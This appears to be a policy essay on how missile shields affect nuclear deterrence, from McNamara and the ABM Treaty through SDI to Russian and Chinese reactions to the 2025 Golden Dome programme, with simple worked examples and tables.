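Pike argues that equal shields would keep the two sides equal to each other but give an advantage to whichever struck first. Suppose A and B each have 400 warheads and a shield that can stop 50. If A fires 300 warheads at B's forces and destroys 90 percent of B's warheads, B has 40 left, and A's shield can stop them all. A still has 100 warheads, and B's shield has used up its interceptors. If B had fired first, their positions would be reversed. Without shields, the attacker would have lost up to 40 cities.

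George Chapline, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the same panel that he knew of no rigorous argument that a leaky shield on one side would make matters worse. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that advises the American military, were working on such arguments. Glenn Kent and David Thaler compared what a state would lose by striking first with what it would lose by being struck first. If it would lose 90 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, the ratio is 0.9. If both sides have that ratio, the product is 0.81, and a product near 1 means that neither gains much by going first. If shields cut each side's loss from striking first to 30, each ratio falls to 0.3 and the product to 0.09.

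A state might attack before a rival finishes building a shield because it expects the shield to neutralize its weapons later. Deaile (2026), in *Missile Defense Reimagined*, traces this concern to two early theorists of deterrence, Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling. Schelling also distrusted civil defense, since a government that believed its people could survive in shelters might be more willing to risk war.

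### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

The American defense secretary Robert McNamara turned this reasoning into policy. By 1964 he was arguing that stability depended on "assured destruction", each side's ability to destroy much of the other's society even after absorbing a first strike. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked to start producing an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system called Nike-X. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* (1985) records the arguments on both sides. Opponents said the Soviet Union would respond by adding missiles or countermeasures that cost much less than the shield. Supporters replied that the Soviet Union couldn't afford such a race and that the United States could stay ahead anyway.

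As in the example above, McNamara proposed answering the shield that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow by putting several warheads on each American missile, each able to hit a separate target. Enough warheads would certainly overwhelm the interceptors. President Johnson, under pressure from Congress to match the Moscow system, agreed to budget money for a shield but not to spend it while he sought talks with the Soviet Union.

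In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, Johnson and McNamara argued to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that limits on defenses were needed to slow the race in offensive missiles. Kosygin was reluctant, and McNamara later recalled him pounding the table and saying that defense was moral and offense immoral. That view is natural for anyone who thinks of a shield as purely protective, but the Soviet government abandoned it within a few years.

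With no talks in prospect, McNamara announced a limited system called Sentinel in a September 1967 speech. He said it would protect Americans against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch, and he spent much of the speech explaining why a shield against the Soviet Union would fail. Sentinel would have put nuclear-armed interceptors near major cities, and many residents objected.

In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same equipment mainly to protect missile silos, bomber bases and Washington. His administration argued that this would not provoke the Soviet Union, because it protected American forces rather than cities. Critics answered that the system depended on a few large radars that an attacker could easily destroy. That August the Senate upheld Safeguard by one vote.

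Talks on strategic arms began in November 1969, and Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on May 26, 1972. It banned any defense of a whole country against long-range missiles. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The treaty also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, since these could become the basis of a nationwide shield.

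One hundred interceptors could do little against the arsenals of the time. If a state had 2,000 warheads and a first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, 200 would remain, and at least 100 would get through even if every interceptor destroyed a warhead. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States built one site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and had shut it down by 1975 because it had little military value on its own.

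The treaty made defenses easier to judge by requiring early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward. There they could detect an attack but were badly placed to guide interceptors across the interior. Satellites could spot violations, and because large radars take years to build, the other side would have warning. In 1983 the United States found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it broke the treaty.

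The National Academies regard the American decision to put several warheads on each missile as dramatic evidence that defenses stimulate offense, since it was largely a response to the Moscow system. Supporters of missile defense reply that Soviet offensive forces kept growing after the 1972 treaty limited shields, so the limits did not stop the race. The treaty removed one reason to build warheads, but each side had others, including the wish to destroy the other's missiles in their silos. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

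### The case for defense

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) accepted that deterrence had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he objected to living under it forever. He asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

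This case is partly moral, since deterrence requires a government to be ready to kill millions of people who had no part in its decisions. It is also practical, because deterrence might fail. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a think tank, objects that deterrence through mutual vulnerability presumes that every leader will be rational and overwhelmingly cautious. Colin Gray and Keith Payne, who helped found the institute, argued in the 1980s for a gradual transition to a world in which defenses dominated. They thought a protected country could also make more believable promises to its allies, because it would risk less by keeping them.

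A shield might be worth having even if it made war more likely. Suppose that without shields there is a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war each year and that a war would kill 100 million people, for an average loss of 100,000 lives a year. If a shield doubled the chance of war but cut the deaths to 30 million, the average loss would fall to 60,000. But if the rival built enough warheads to bring the deaths back to 100 million, the average loss would rise to 200,000. Much of the debate is therefore about whether a rival would build more weapons and could afford to.

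Supporters also argued that a partial shield could discourage a first strike. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* attributes instability in a crisis mainly to the absence of defenses, because unprotected missiles invite attack. Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of 500 silos, and either one would destroy its target. With no defense, no silo survives. If a shield stops half the warheads at random, about 125 silos survive, and their owner can retaliate.

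This is a good argument for defending missiles, and it agrees with Jervis's distinction between missile fields and cities. But a nationwide shield protects both. It makes its owner's retaliation more certain and the rival's less certain, and the rival can't tell which effect the owner wanted.

In the speech proposing the shield, Reagan acknowledged that defenses raise "certain problems and ambiguities" and that if "paired with offensive systems, they can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". Yet he also promised to maintain the nuclear deterrent and modernize American strategic forces, since allies relied on them and a shield might take decades. The United States would therefore have had the combination he warned about for many years. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, objected within days. According to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, he called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet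 Union" and insisted that nobody could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Supporters of the American shield judged a Soviet one in much the same way. Four years after his speech, Reagan (1987) said it would be dangerous if the Soviet Union had a defense and the United States did not. The Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* recommended that the United States respond to a Soviet shield with decoys, maneuvering warheads and more bombers and cruise missiles, the same measures that opponents of SDI expected from Moscow.

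### Nitze's criteria and the transition

Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, tried to set conditions under which a shield would not make matters worse. On February 20, 1985, he described a plan, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2010), in which the two sides would make deep cuts in nuclear arms for ten years and might then move to effective non-nuclear defenses. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, presents the plan as a way to connect Reagan's vision of a world without nuclear weapons to something achievable.

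Nitze set two tests for any shield. It had to be able to survive a direct attack, or the defenses would be "tempting targets", as Time quoted him. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that stopping one more warhead had to cost less than adding one. A rival would then have no reason to try to overwhelm the shield.

Nitze's cost test has a weakness when a rival's forces are vulnerable to a first strike. Suppose a warhead costs 1 and stopping it costs 5. The shield fails the test against an intact arsenal. But if only one warhead in ten would survive a first strike, the rival must build ten more to add one to its retaliation, at a cost of 10. The shield now passes, although it is useful only to a state that has struck first. If half the rival's warheads would survive, it needs only two more, at a cost of 2, and the shield fails again. Whether a shield passes can therefore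 depend as much on how safe the rival's missiles are as on the price of interceptors.

The transition is the hardest part of the plan. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads, a first strike would destroy 90 percent of them, and both are building shields over their cities at the same pace:

| Warheads each shield can stop | Arriving in retaliation after a first strike | Arriving if an intact force attacks |
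|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 950 |
| 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Retaliation protects both sides at the top of the table, and their shields protect them at the bottom. In between, from 100 to nearly 1,000, neither retaliation nor shields protect them. Either side could strike first and escape retaliation, and either could suffer a devastating attack if it waited.

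Deep cuts in offensive arms narrow this dangerous range of shield sizes, but they also make it start with much smaller shields. With 200 warheads on each side, the range runs from shields that stop 20 warheads, which is then enough to cancel retaliation, to shields that stop 200. Nitze's plan to make cuts first and build shields later would therefore make each interceptor matter more.

Many scientists doubted that the two sides could reach the bottom of the table. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, judged that the programme was unlikely ever to protect the whole country but would greatly expand the arms race. Panofsky, in *The Continuing Impact of the Nuclear Revolution*, explained why nuclear weapons make defense much harder. The German air force lost about 10 percent of its aircraft on each mission over Britain in 1940. At that rate, only about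 a third of a force remains after ten missions, so stopping one aircraft in ten was enough for the defense to win. A nuclear attacker needs only one mission, and a single warhead can destroy a city.

Most supporters did not claim that a shield would be perfect, and according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet-China Relations and Strategic Defense*, few even sought a perfect one. They wanted defenses good enough to make nuclear weapons gradually less useful. Such a shield would belong in the middle of the table.

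### Glaser's objection to good defenses

Most critics of SDI argued that it would not work. In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), Glaser instead supposed that both superpowers had highly effective or even perfect defenses, and compared that world with one in which each could destroy the other.

Glaser's main concern was that small gains in offensive capability would matter much more between states with perfect shields than between states vulnerable to each other's retaliation. If two states can each land 1,000 warheads after absorbing a first strike, and one finds a way to land 100 more, nothing important changes. If both have perfect shields and one finds a way to get ten warheads through, it can suddenly destroy ten cities without fear of retaliation. Knowing this, each side would work hard to penetrate the other's shield and would suspect the other of being close to success. Glaser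 therefore expected the arms race to be more intense than under mutual vulnerability.

He also argued that perfect shields would remove the nuclear danger that made the superpowers cautious about fighting each other with conventional weapons. Two countries that could not destroy each other might go to war as the European powers did in 1914 and 1939. Supporters could answer that such a war would kill fewer people than a nuclear one. But a conventional war would be more likely, and either side's shield might fail during it.

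Glaser's argument is strongest against the idea that a perfect shield would end the problem. It is weaker as a defense of the existing situation, because it depends on mutual vulnerability lasting indefinitely without an accident or a reckless leader. The superpowers did not fully trust mutual vulnerability themselves. According to a letter in Inference, both kept the option of striking the other's nuclear forces and thought limited defenses could be useful.

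### Later models

Analysts still disagree about what share of weapons would survive a first strike. In the example of 400 warheads and a shield that stops 50, no warheads get through if 10 percent survive, but 30 do if 20 percent survive. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter argued that the United States should not try to gain the ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. Green and Long replied that mobile missiles may be easier to hunt than Glaser and Fetter had allowed, pointing to stealthy drones, sensors left on the ground, and automated systems that combine the data quickly. Much of the evidence is secret, as they acknowledged, so a rival's planners would have to guess how many of their weapons would survive, and the lower their guess, the more a shield would alarm them.

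The political scientist Robert Powell showed that a shield can matter even if nobody is planning a first strike. His *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) treats a crisis as a contest in taking risks. Neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war, but each can let the danger grow until the other gives way. Powell concluded that a shield would make the United States more willing to press a small nuclear state, which would then be more likely to back down. But unless the shield was very good, the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States could rise.

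As a simplified example, suppose the United States considers a nuclear strike on one of its cities 20 times as bad as losing a dispute with a smaller state. Without a shield, it should accept at most a 5 percent chance that the smaller state launches. With a shield that stops half of all missiles, it can accept a 10 percent chance. At that limit, the chance that a missile gets through is still 5 percent, so Americans are no safer than before. The smaller state must now give way sooner or face twice the risk of a war that would probably destroy it.

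## How Russia and China have read American missile shields

A modest shield should worry a state with a few hundred warheads more than a state with thousands, because fewer warheads from the smaller arsenal would survive a first strike. But Russia objected earlier and more loudly than China to the small system that the United States built after leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, so the two states were not judging American shields by that measure alone. President Trump ordered a much larger shield, Golden Dome, in January 2025, and both states objected before anyone had designed it.

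### The end of the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. He argued that both countries now faced greater threats from terrorists and "rogue states" than from each other. "Rogue states" was the American term for hostile governments such as those of North Korea and Iran, which might soon have long-range missiles. The treaty forbade a defense of the whole country against even one such missile.

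Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. He had already privately pledged "asymmetric" countermeasures in 2000, according to *Golden Dome for America*, a survey of Russian and Chinese reactions by Raymond Wang and Lachlan MacKenzie for CSIS, a Washington research institute. Such countermeasures are weapons that can get past a shield, rather than a Russian shield to match the American one.

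In May 2002 Putin and Bush signed a treaty to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within ten years. *Golden Dome* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, notes that the two countries agreed on these cuts even though the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier treaty that had never come into force. START II would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, and multiple warheads had been McNamara's answer to the Moscow shield. Russia also had a financial reason to drop the treaty, since replacing its large missiles with many single-warhead ones would have cost a great deal.

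The United States went on to build ground-based midcourse defense, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. In *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, an assessment for the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) writes that the United States kept the number small because it was planning for North Korea and Iran, not for the advanced missiles of Russia or China. Moric (2025) reports in *Dome of Delusion* that a single interceptor has hit its target 56 percent of the time in scripted tests, against targets that did not try to evade it and never carried more than one warhead.

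Suppose, generously, that the interceptors would do as well in war as in these tests, and that the rival uses no decoys. Suppose also that an American first strike destroys 90 percent of the rival's warheads, and that the United States spreads its 44 interceptors evenly over the rest.

| Warheads able to reach the United States | Left after a first strike | Arriving despite 44 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
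| 100 | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 400 | 40 | about 17 |
| 1,550 | 155 | about 130 |

The bottom row is Russia's position under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China was much nearer the top. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's whole stockpile to be in the low 200s, and some of those warheads could not reach the United States. So China, unlike Russia, had reason to worry about the shield as it stood, at least if its planners trusted the American test results more than most American scientists did.

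### The sites in Europe

In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop long-range missiles from Iran. Ten more interceptors would barely have changed the bottom row of the table. Putin objected anyway, and offered the Americans shared use of a radar that Russia ran in Azerbaijan. The offer was a reasonable way to test whether the system was meant for Iran, because a radar there could watch that country. American officials replied that the radar might supplement the Polish and Czech sites but could not replace them.

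Barack Obama cancelled the plan in 2009. He substituted a smaller interceptor, the SM-3, on ships and at sites in Romania and Poland, and intended to add a faster version that could hit some intercontinental missiles. In 2013 his administration dropped the faster version, the part of his new plan most clearly relevant to Russia's arsenal, but Russian officials kept objecting. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian negotiators wanted "legally-binding guarantees" that American defenses would not be aimed at Russia's strategic forces, and never got them. They did get a line in the preamble to New START acknowledging that offensive and defensive arms affect each other. When the Senate approved the treaty, it declared that the treaty did not restrict American missile defenses.

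Russia's better arguments were about how else the sites could be used. The launchers in Romania were a type that American ships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, so Russia claimed that the site could be used to attack as well as defend. American officials answered that the land version lacked the necessary equipment and software. In August 2019, weeks after the treaty banning ground-launched missiles of that range ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a launcher of this type on land.

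In 2020 an American ship used a newer SM-3 interceptor to destroy a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. Moric points out that this has happened only once, with the launch time and path known in advance. Even so, an interceptor that the United States had presented as protection for its allies against regional missiles now had some use against the kind of missile Russia would retaliate with.

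Obama said in Prague in 2009 that if the Iranian threat disappeared, so would the main reason for the European shield. When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, reminded him of this. The United States kept building and answered, correctly, that the agreement did not limit Iran's missiles. But a Russian official who already doubted that the sites were meant to counter Iran would have become more doubtful, while an American official would have seen no inconsistency.

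### The THAAD battery in South Korea

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to station a Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) battery in South Korea. THAAD hits missiles as they descend towards their targets. Its interceptors have a range of about 200 kilometres, so they could not reach a Chinese missile on its way to America.

Chinese officials and analysts objected to the battery's radar, which they said could see deep into China, follow missiles soon after launch, and help interceptors elsewhere tell warheads from decoys. The United States replied that it would run the radar in a short-range mode and watch only North Korea, but outsiders could not easily check which mode it was in. However, two American radars of the same model already stood in Japan, which limited how much a third could add.

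Beijing restricted group tours to South Korea and shut most of the stores in China run by Lotte, the company that had provided land for the battery. The two governments settled the dispute in October 2017 with the battery still in place. South Korea said it was not considering more batteries, would not join an American regional missile defense network, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance.

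China tolerated the radar it had called a threat in return for assurances about what would not follow. That was a poor deal if the radar was its main worry. The deal makes more sense if China mostly feared the growth of an American network or wanted to loosen South Korea's ties with Washington, but the episode doesn't show which.

### Weapons that go around a shield

In a speech on March 1, 2018, Putin presented a set of new weapons as Russia's answer to the end of the ABM Treaty and the American missile shields that followed. They included Sarmat, a heavy missile; Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle that can manoeuvre on its way to the target; Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor; and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that steers itself across an ocean. He told other governments that they had not listened to Russia before and should listen now.

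On October 26, 2025, Putin claimed a successful test of Burevestnik, and three days later he announced one of Poseidon. Facini and Stewart (2025), in *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, describe how each is meant to avoid American defenses. Burevestnik would stay in the atmosphere, fly long detours and keep away from radars, and Poseidon would travel under water, so interceptors that work in space could not reach either.

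By Jervis's standards these weapons look retaliatory, since a torpedo that needs a day or more to cross an ocean is too slow to destroy missiles in their silos. Facini and Stewart worry that weapons arriving by unexpected routes reduce warning and could make governments more nervous in a crisis. Russia didn't need them to defeat 44 interceptors, which would have stopped only about 25 of its surviving warheads. They make more sense as insurance against a shield that did not yet exist. They may also have been for show. Facini and Stewart describe Putin's justification as explicit, "if not legitimate".

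### What Trump ordered in 2025

The limits on the American shield had been loosening for some time. A 1999 law made it policy to defend the country against a "limited" missile attack. Peters records that Congress dropped the word "limited" in the defense act for fiscal year 2017, but that the act for 2020 still relied on nuclear deterrence against Russian and Chinese missiles. The act for 2024 then removed what Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, called outdated limits on aiming defenses at "near-peer adversaries" (Via Satellite, 2025).

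Trump went much further a week after taking office, in Executive Order 14186, published by the White House as *The Iron Dome for America*. He noted that since 2002 official policy had been only to stay ahead of rogue states and accidental launches. He then told the Pentagon to plan a defense against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which brought in Russia and China. The plans had to include:

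- large numbers of space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines are burning
- a last layer of interceptors against a "countervalue" attack, meaning an attack on cities
- ways to defeat missiles "prior to launch"

In the same order, Trump promised to guarantee the United States' own second-strike capability. The order thus combines protected cities, secure American missiles and a way of destroying the other side's missiles on the ground. A Russian or Chinese planner who believes that missile shields weaken retaliation will find every element of that argument in it. The drafters may have been thinking of a North Korean launcher caught preparing to fire, but they did not limit the order to such cases, and the missile's owner would see an attack before launch as a first strike.

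On May 20, 2025, Trump announced that the system, by then called Golden Dome, would take three years and cost $175 billion. Later estimates vary widely, mainly because they cover different things.

| Who and when | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | The whole system, in three years |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2025 | $161–542 billion | Space-based interceptors for one or two North Korean missiles, over 20 years |
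| General Michael Guetlein, programme head, March 2026 | $185 billion | The system as the Pentagon plans it |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | An illustrative nationwide system, over 20 years |

Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, reports the figures from May 2025, and Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system* gives Guetlein's. Hussein (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office called its 2026 design "one illustrative approach". NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that Guetlein told lawmakers that outsiders multiply the price of old systems and "get these really large numbers".

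The orbital layer accounts for most of the Congressional Budget Office's 2026 cost estimate for Golden Dome. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* puts the layer at $743 billion, with satellites that cost $22 million each and last five years. A full set of 7,800 interceptors therefore costs about $172 billion, and the four sets needed over twenty years cost nearly $690 billion. The layer could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, while China has built about 300 new silos since 2020.

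In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, written for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) estimate that the constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending mostly on how long the target missile's engines burn. They conclude that Russia and China could easily find effective countermeasures. The orbital layer may never be deployed. Capaccio's *SpaceX, Anduril among companies to win Golden Dome contracts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Space Force gave 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for prototypes. The same month, Guetlein told Congress that high costs might keep the interceptors out of the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Evidence on testing is thin, but a regional Russian outlet, 72news.ru (2026), reported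 in September that contractors had successfully tested the first spacecraft for the project and that money problems threatened to halt it.

New START expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its part in the treaty three years earlier over the war in Ukraine, not over missile shields. It later proposed that both countries extend the arrangement by a year, but Trump did not respond, according to IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026). For the first time since 1972, the two largest nuclear powers have no treaty limiting either their long-range missiles or their defenses against them.

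### What each side says it fears

In the executive order, Trump called missile attack "the most catastrophic threat facing the United States". Supporters of the shield mostly describe a smaller danger than all-out war. Peters worries that Russia or China, losing a conventional war, might fire a few missiles at American targets to frighten Washington into giving in, assuming that the United States would not answer a limited strike with a massive one.

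Russia and China set out their fears about American missile defense in a joint statement of May 8, 2025, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). They described an attacker that strikes first and then uses its shield "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They also accused Washington of seeking "strategic invulnerability" and of refusing to admit any link between offensive and defensive arms. Liang notes that the statement was much longer and more specific than the two governments' brief complaint about American missile defense in 2019.

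The two governments were objecting to several things at once, and they do not all call for the same response.

Neither Russia nor China seems very afraid of the existing American interceptors. Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov, whom Wang and MacKenzie quote, said in May 2025 that Golden Dome "must be taken very seriously", but also that Russia's strategic systems could "reliably break through" any defense. China had more reason to worry when its arsenal was small, and it has less with each warhead it adds.

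Russian officials have long told Americans that their missile defense has no fixed limits, whatever its stated purpose. Russians who doubted in 2007 that the system would stay limited to rogue states turned out to be right, although the Americans who gave that assurance may have meant it. Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors explains why Moscow wanted legally binding guarantees. Secrecy about the system's design adds to the fear. Chinese writers have guessed at the design, and Wang and MacKenzie describe one article whose list of likely parts ranged from undersea sensors to airborne lasers.

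Some Chinese analysts give the announcement as much weight as any hardware. Wang and MacKenzie quote the phrase "a public abandonment of strategic stability" and judge that this perceived message may matter at least as much as whatever the programme builds. Guo Xiaobing, who heads an arms control centre at a Chinese state research institute, stresses that Washington has explicitly aimed a shield at Russia and China for the first time. On this reading, cancelling the orbital interceptors because they cost too much would do little to reassure Beijing, since the United States would still have the same aim.

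In 2026 Russia and China have complained mainly about the growth of American missile defences and the intent behind them. In May, Putin and Xi Jinping said in another joint statement that Golden Dome threatened strategic stability, and they blamed Washington for failing to work on a replacement for New START, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). They objected to a shield meant to counter missiles at every stage, including before launch, according to the summary in Washinmura's *China-Russia Joint Statement Criticizes US 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense System* (2026). In August, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the programme included offensive strike capabilities despite its declared defensive nature, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported.

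In September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said publicly that the United States already had weapons in orbit. Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space* (2026) describes this as the first such admission. Meink was not talking about interceptors for Golden Dome. But the following month a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, cited the orbital weapons and Golden Dome together at the United Nations as proof of aggressive intent, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

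### Reasons to discount the objections

Russia and China may have wanted larger and newer arsenals for reasons unrelated to missile defense. China's stockpile passed 600 warheads in 2024, by the Pentagon's count, and may exceed 1,000 by 2030. Most of this growth came before Golden Dome, while the United States still had the same 44 interceptors. China might have expanded its arsenal without any American shield, either to deter American intervention over Taiwan or because it thought a great power should have a great power's arsenal. Wang and MacKenzie expect Beijing to treat Golden Dome as a vindication of its build-up, but that would not mean that American missile defense caused it.

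Facini and Stewart anticipate this argument from the shield's supporters and give the other side's likely answer, that the programmes came before Golden Dome but after the American effort to escape mutual vulnerability began. This answer has some merit, since Soviet work on gliders of the Avangard type goes back to the 1980s, when Moscow was looking for a reply to Reagan's shield. But an explanation that can attribute any new Russian weapon to some past, present or proposed American shield is very hard to disprove.

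The objections also help Russia and China diplomatically by giving them a common cause, putting pressure on American allies such as South Korea, and supporting their draft treaty against weapons in space. Some of the objections are hard to reconcile with the two countries' own conduct. Wang and MacKenzie point to reports that Russia plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and to China's test of a system that releases a warhead from a partial orbit. In 2026 China endorsed a freeze at the New START limits, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. Beijing gave up nothing by doing so, because the limits applied only to Russia and the United States.

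None of this proves that the fear is feigned, since a government can exploit a fear it really has. The money and trade a government gives up are better evidence of its fear than its official statements, which are easy to make. China lost some trade by imposing sanctions on South Korea, and Russia has paid for two decades of work on exotic weapons.

Russian and Chinese experts' doubts about Golden Dome are harder to interpret. Chinese writers cite American debt, weak industry and past failures, and Russian ones wonder whether the next president will pay for it. If they are confident that the shield will fail, they have little reason to build against it. But Moscow has to tell its own public and Washington that its deterrent works, so it would say the shield will fail whether or not it believed that. Even a planner who gives the shield a one-in-five chance of working may prepare for it, because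 new missiles take years to build and the shield might be ready first. Wang and MacKenzie think Russia could start adjusting its forces before it knows what Golden Dome is.

### The American case

American supporters of the shield argue that there is no stable balance for it to upset. Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, point out that China has tripled its arsenal since 2020 and Russia has fielded new kinds of nuclear weapon. They see "no sign" that either country seeks balance. They add that both countries would object to any strong American defense, with or without interceptors in space, and that both have been building their own defenses.

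That last comparison is only partly sound. Russia keeps its system around Moscow, and China has tested an interceptor against an intermediate-range missile, but Liang notes that neither has announced a large nationwide shield. Russia's defenses mostly protect its leaders, command posts and nuclear forces, which by Jervis's reasoning threatens rivals less than a shield over cities would.

Swope and Dalton also argue that a weapon is offensive or defensive mainly according to its use, and that governments should explain their intentions in talks. But, as with tanks, other states learn how a weapon will be used only in war. Swope and Dalton argue more candidly that the United States should seek superiority rather than balance, and that superiority through defense is better than superiority through offensive arms. This is close to what Russia and China allege about American aims. The disagreement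 is over whether other states can be safe beside a country that has achieved superiority.

Peters makes a more limited case, that a shield able to stop at least a hundred nuclear-armed missiles would rule out a small coercive strike. An enemy would have to launch more than a hundred missiles to get through, which would almost certainly bring massive retaliation, so the enemy would probably launch none. Such a shield would hardly reduce the damage from an all-out Russian attack.

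This is a good argument against the danger Peters describes. But if China has 1,000 warheads by 2030, a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of them would leave 100, and if each were on its own missile, the shield could stop them all. A shield sized to protect Americans from a small attack could therefore also cancel China's retaliation. Russia, left with 155 of its 1,550 warheads after the same strike, would still land 55.

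Costs in such a contest favour the attacker. Moric estimates that a long-range missile with its silo costs about $42 million and a ship-based interceptor about $60 million. If a missile carries five warheads and no interceptor misses, the defender spends $300 million to stop it, about seven times what the attacker spent. Allowing for a mix of interceptors, Moric finds that the United States would have to spend 8 times as much as the attacker in the best case, and 70 times as much if half the interceptors missed and the missiles carried decoys. Swope and Dalton reply that every military advance invites a counter, and that nobody gives up stealth aircraft just because rivals are working on better radar. But unlike better radar, additional missiles can destroy American cities.

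### What would show that a shield caused a build-up

A Russian or Chinese build-up that follows an American missile shield may be unrelated to it. Evidence of a connection would be a build-up that starts or speeds up after the shield does, consists of weapons suited to beating a shield, and slows when the shield shrinks. The best evidence would be records of officials giving the shield as their reason in private, where they had no audience to impress.

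| Evidence of a shield's effect | Russia since 2002 | China since 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Weak: warhead numbers fell for years after 2002 | Weak: the fastest growth came around 2020, with the American system unchanged |
| Type of weapon | Strong: Burevestnik, Poseidon and Avangard are all built to get past defenses | Mixed: orbital and hypersonic weapons fit, but new silos mainly add numbers |
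| Response to a smaller shield | Against: objections continued after the United States dropped the faster SM-3 | No clear case |
| Private records | Slight: Putin's pledge in 2000 | Closed |

American defenses, and the fear that they would grow, probably influenced which weapons Russia chose to develop. They did not stop Russia from reducing its arsenal, though a poor country with ageing Soviet missiles might have cut even deeper if the ABM Treaty had survived. The evidence that American defenses influenced China is weaker. China's arsenal was small enough for 44 interceptors to matter, which gave it a motive to strengthen that arsenal, but it had other motives too, and the evidence that could show how much each one mattered is in closed archives.

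Golden Dome is too new to have had much effect, and the end of New START has made its effects harder to detect. If Russia now puts more warheads on its missiles, it may be responding to the shield or simply using the freedom it gained when the treaty ended. The most useful evidence could come if Congress or the Pentagon drops the interceptors in space, as Guetlein suggested they might. If Russia and China then slow the programmes they have justified by the shield, their stated fears will look more genuine. Facini and Stewart propose testing those fears through negotiation, with Washington offering limits on space-based interceptors in return for limits on Russian and Chinese weapons such as Poseidon and partial-orbit bombers. A refusal would also be informative, though Beijing might refuse simply because it has usually avoided formal talks about its nuclear forces.

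## Systems that can reach threats anywhere

The 44 American interceptors in Alaska and California can act only on missiles already heading for North America. Interceptors in orbit would pass over Russia, China and nearly every other country each day, and could attack a missile within minutes of its launch. They would let Golden Dome act against threats almost anywhere, including inside or above other states' territory.

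How much outsiders have to fear from such a system depends on three properties:

- its reach, or how much of the world it can act in
- the range of threats it can handle, from one kind of weapon to almost anything
- the freedom of its controller, whoever that is, to decide what counts as a threat, and to change that decision without others knowing or being able to prevent it

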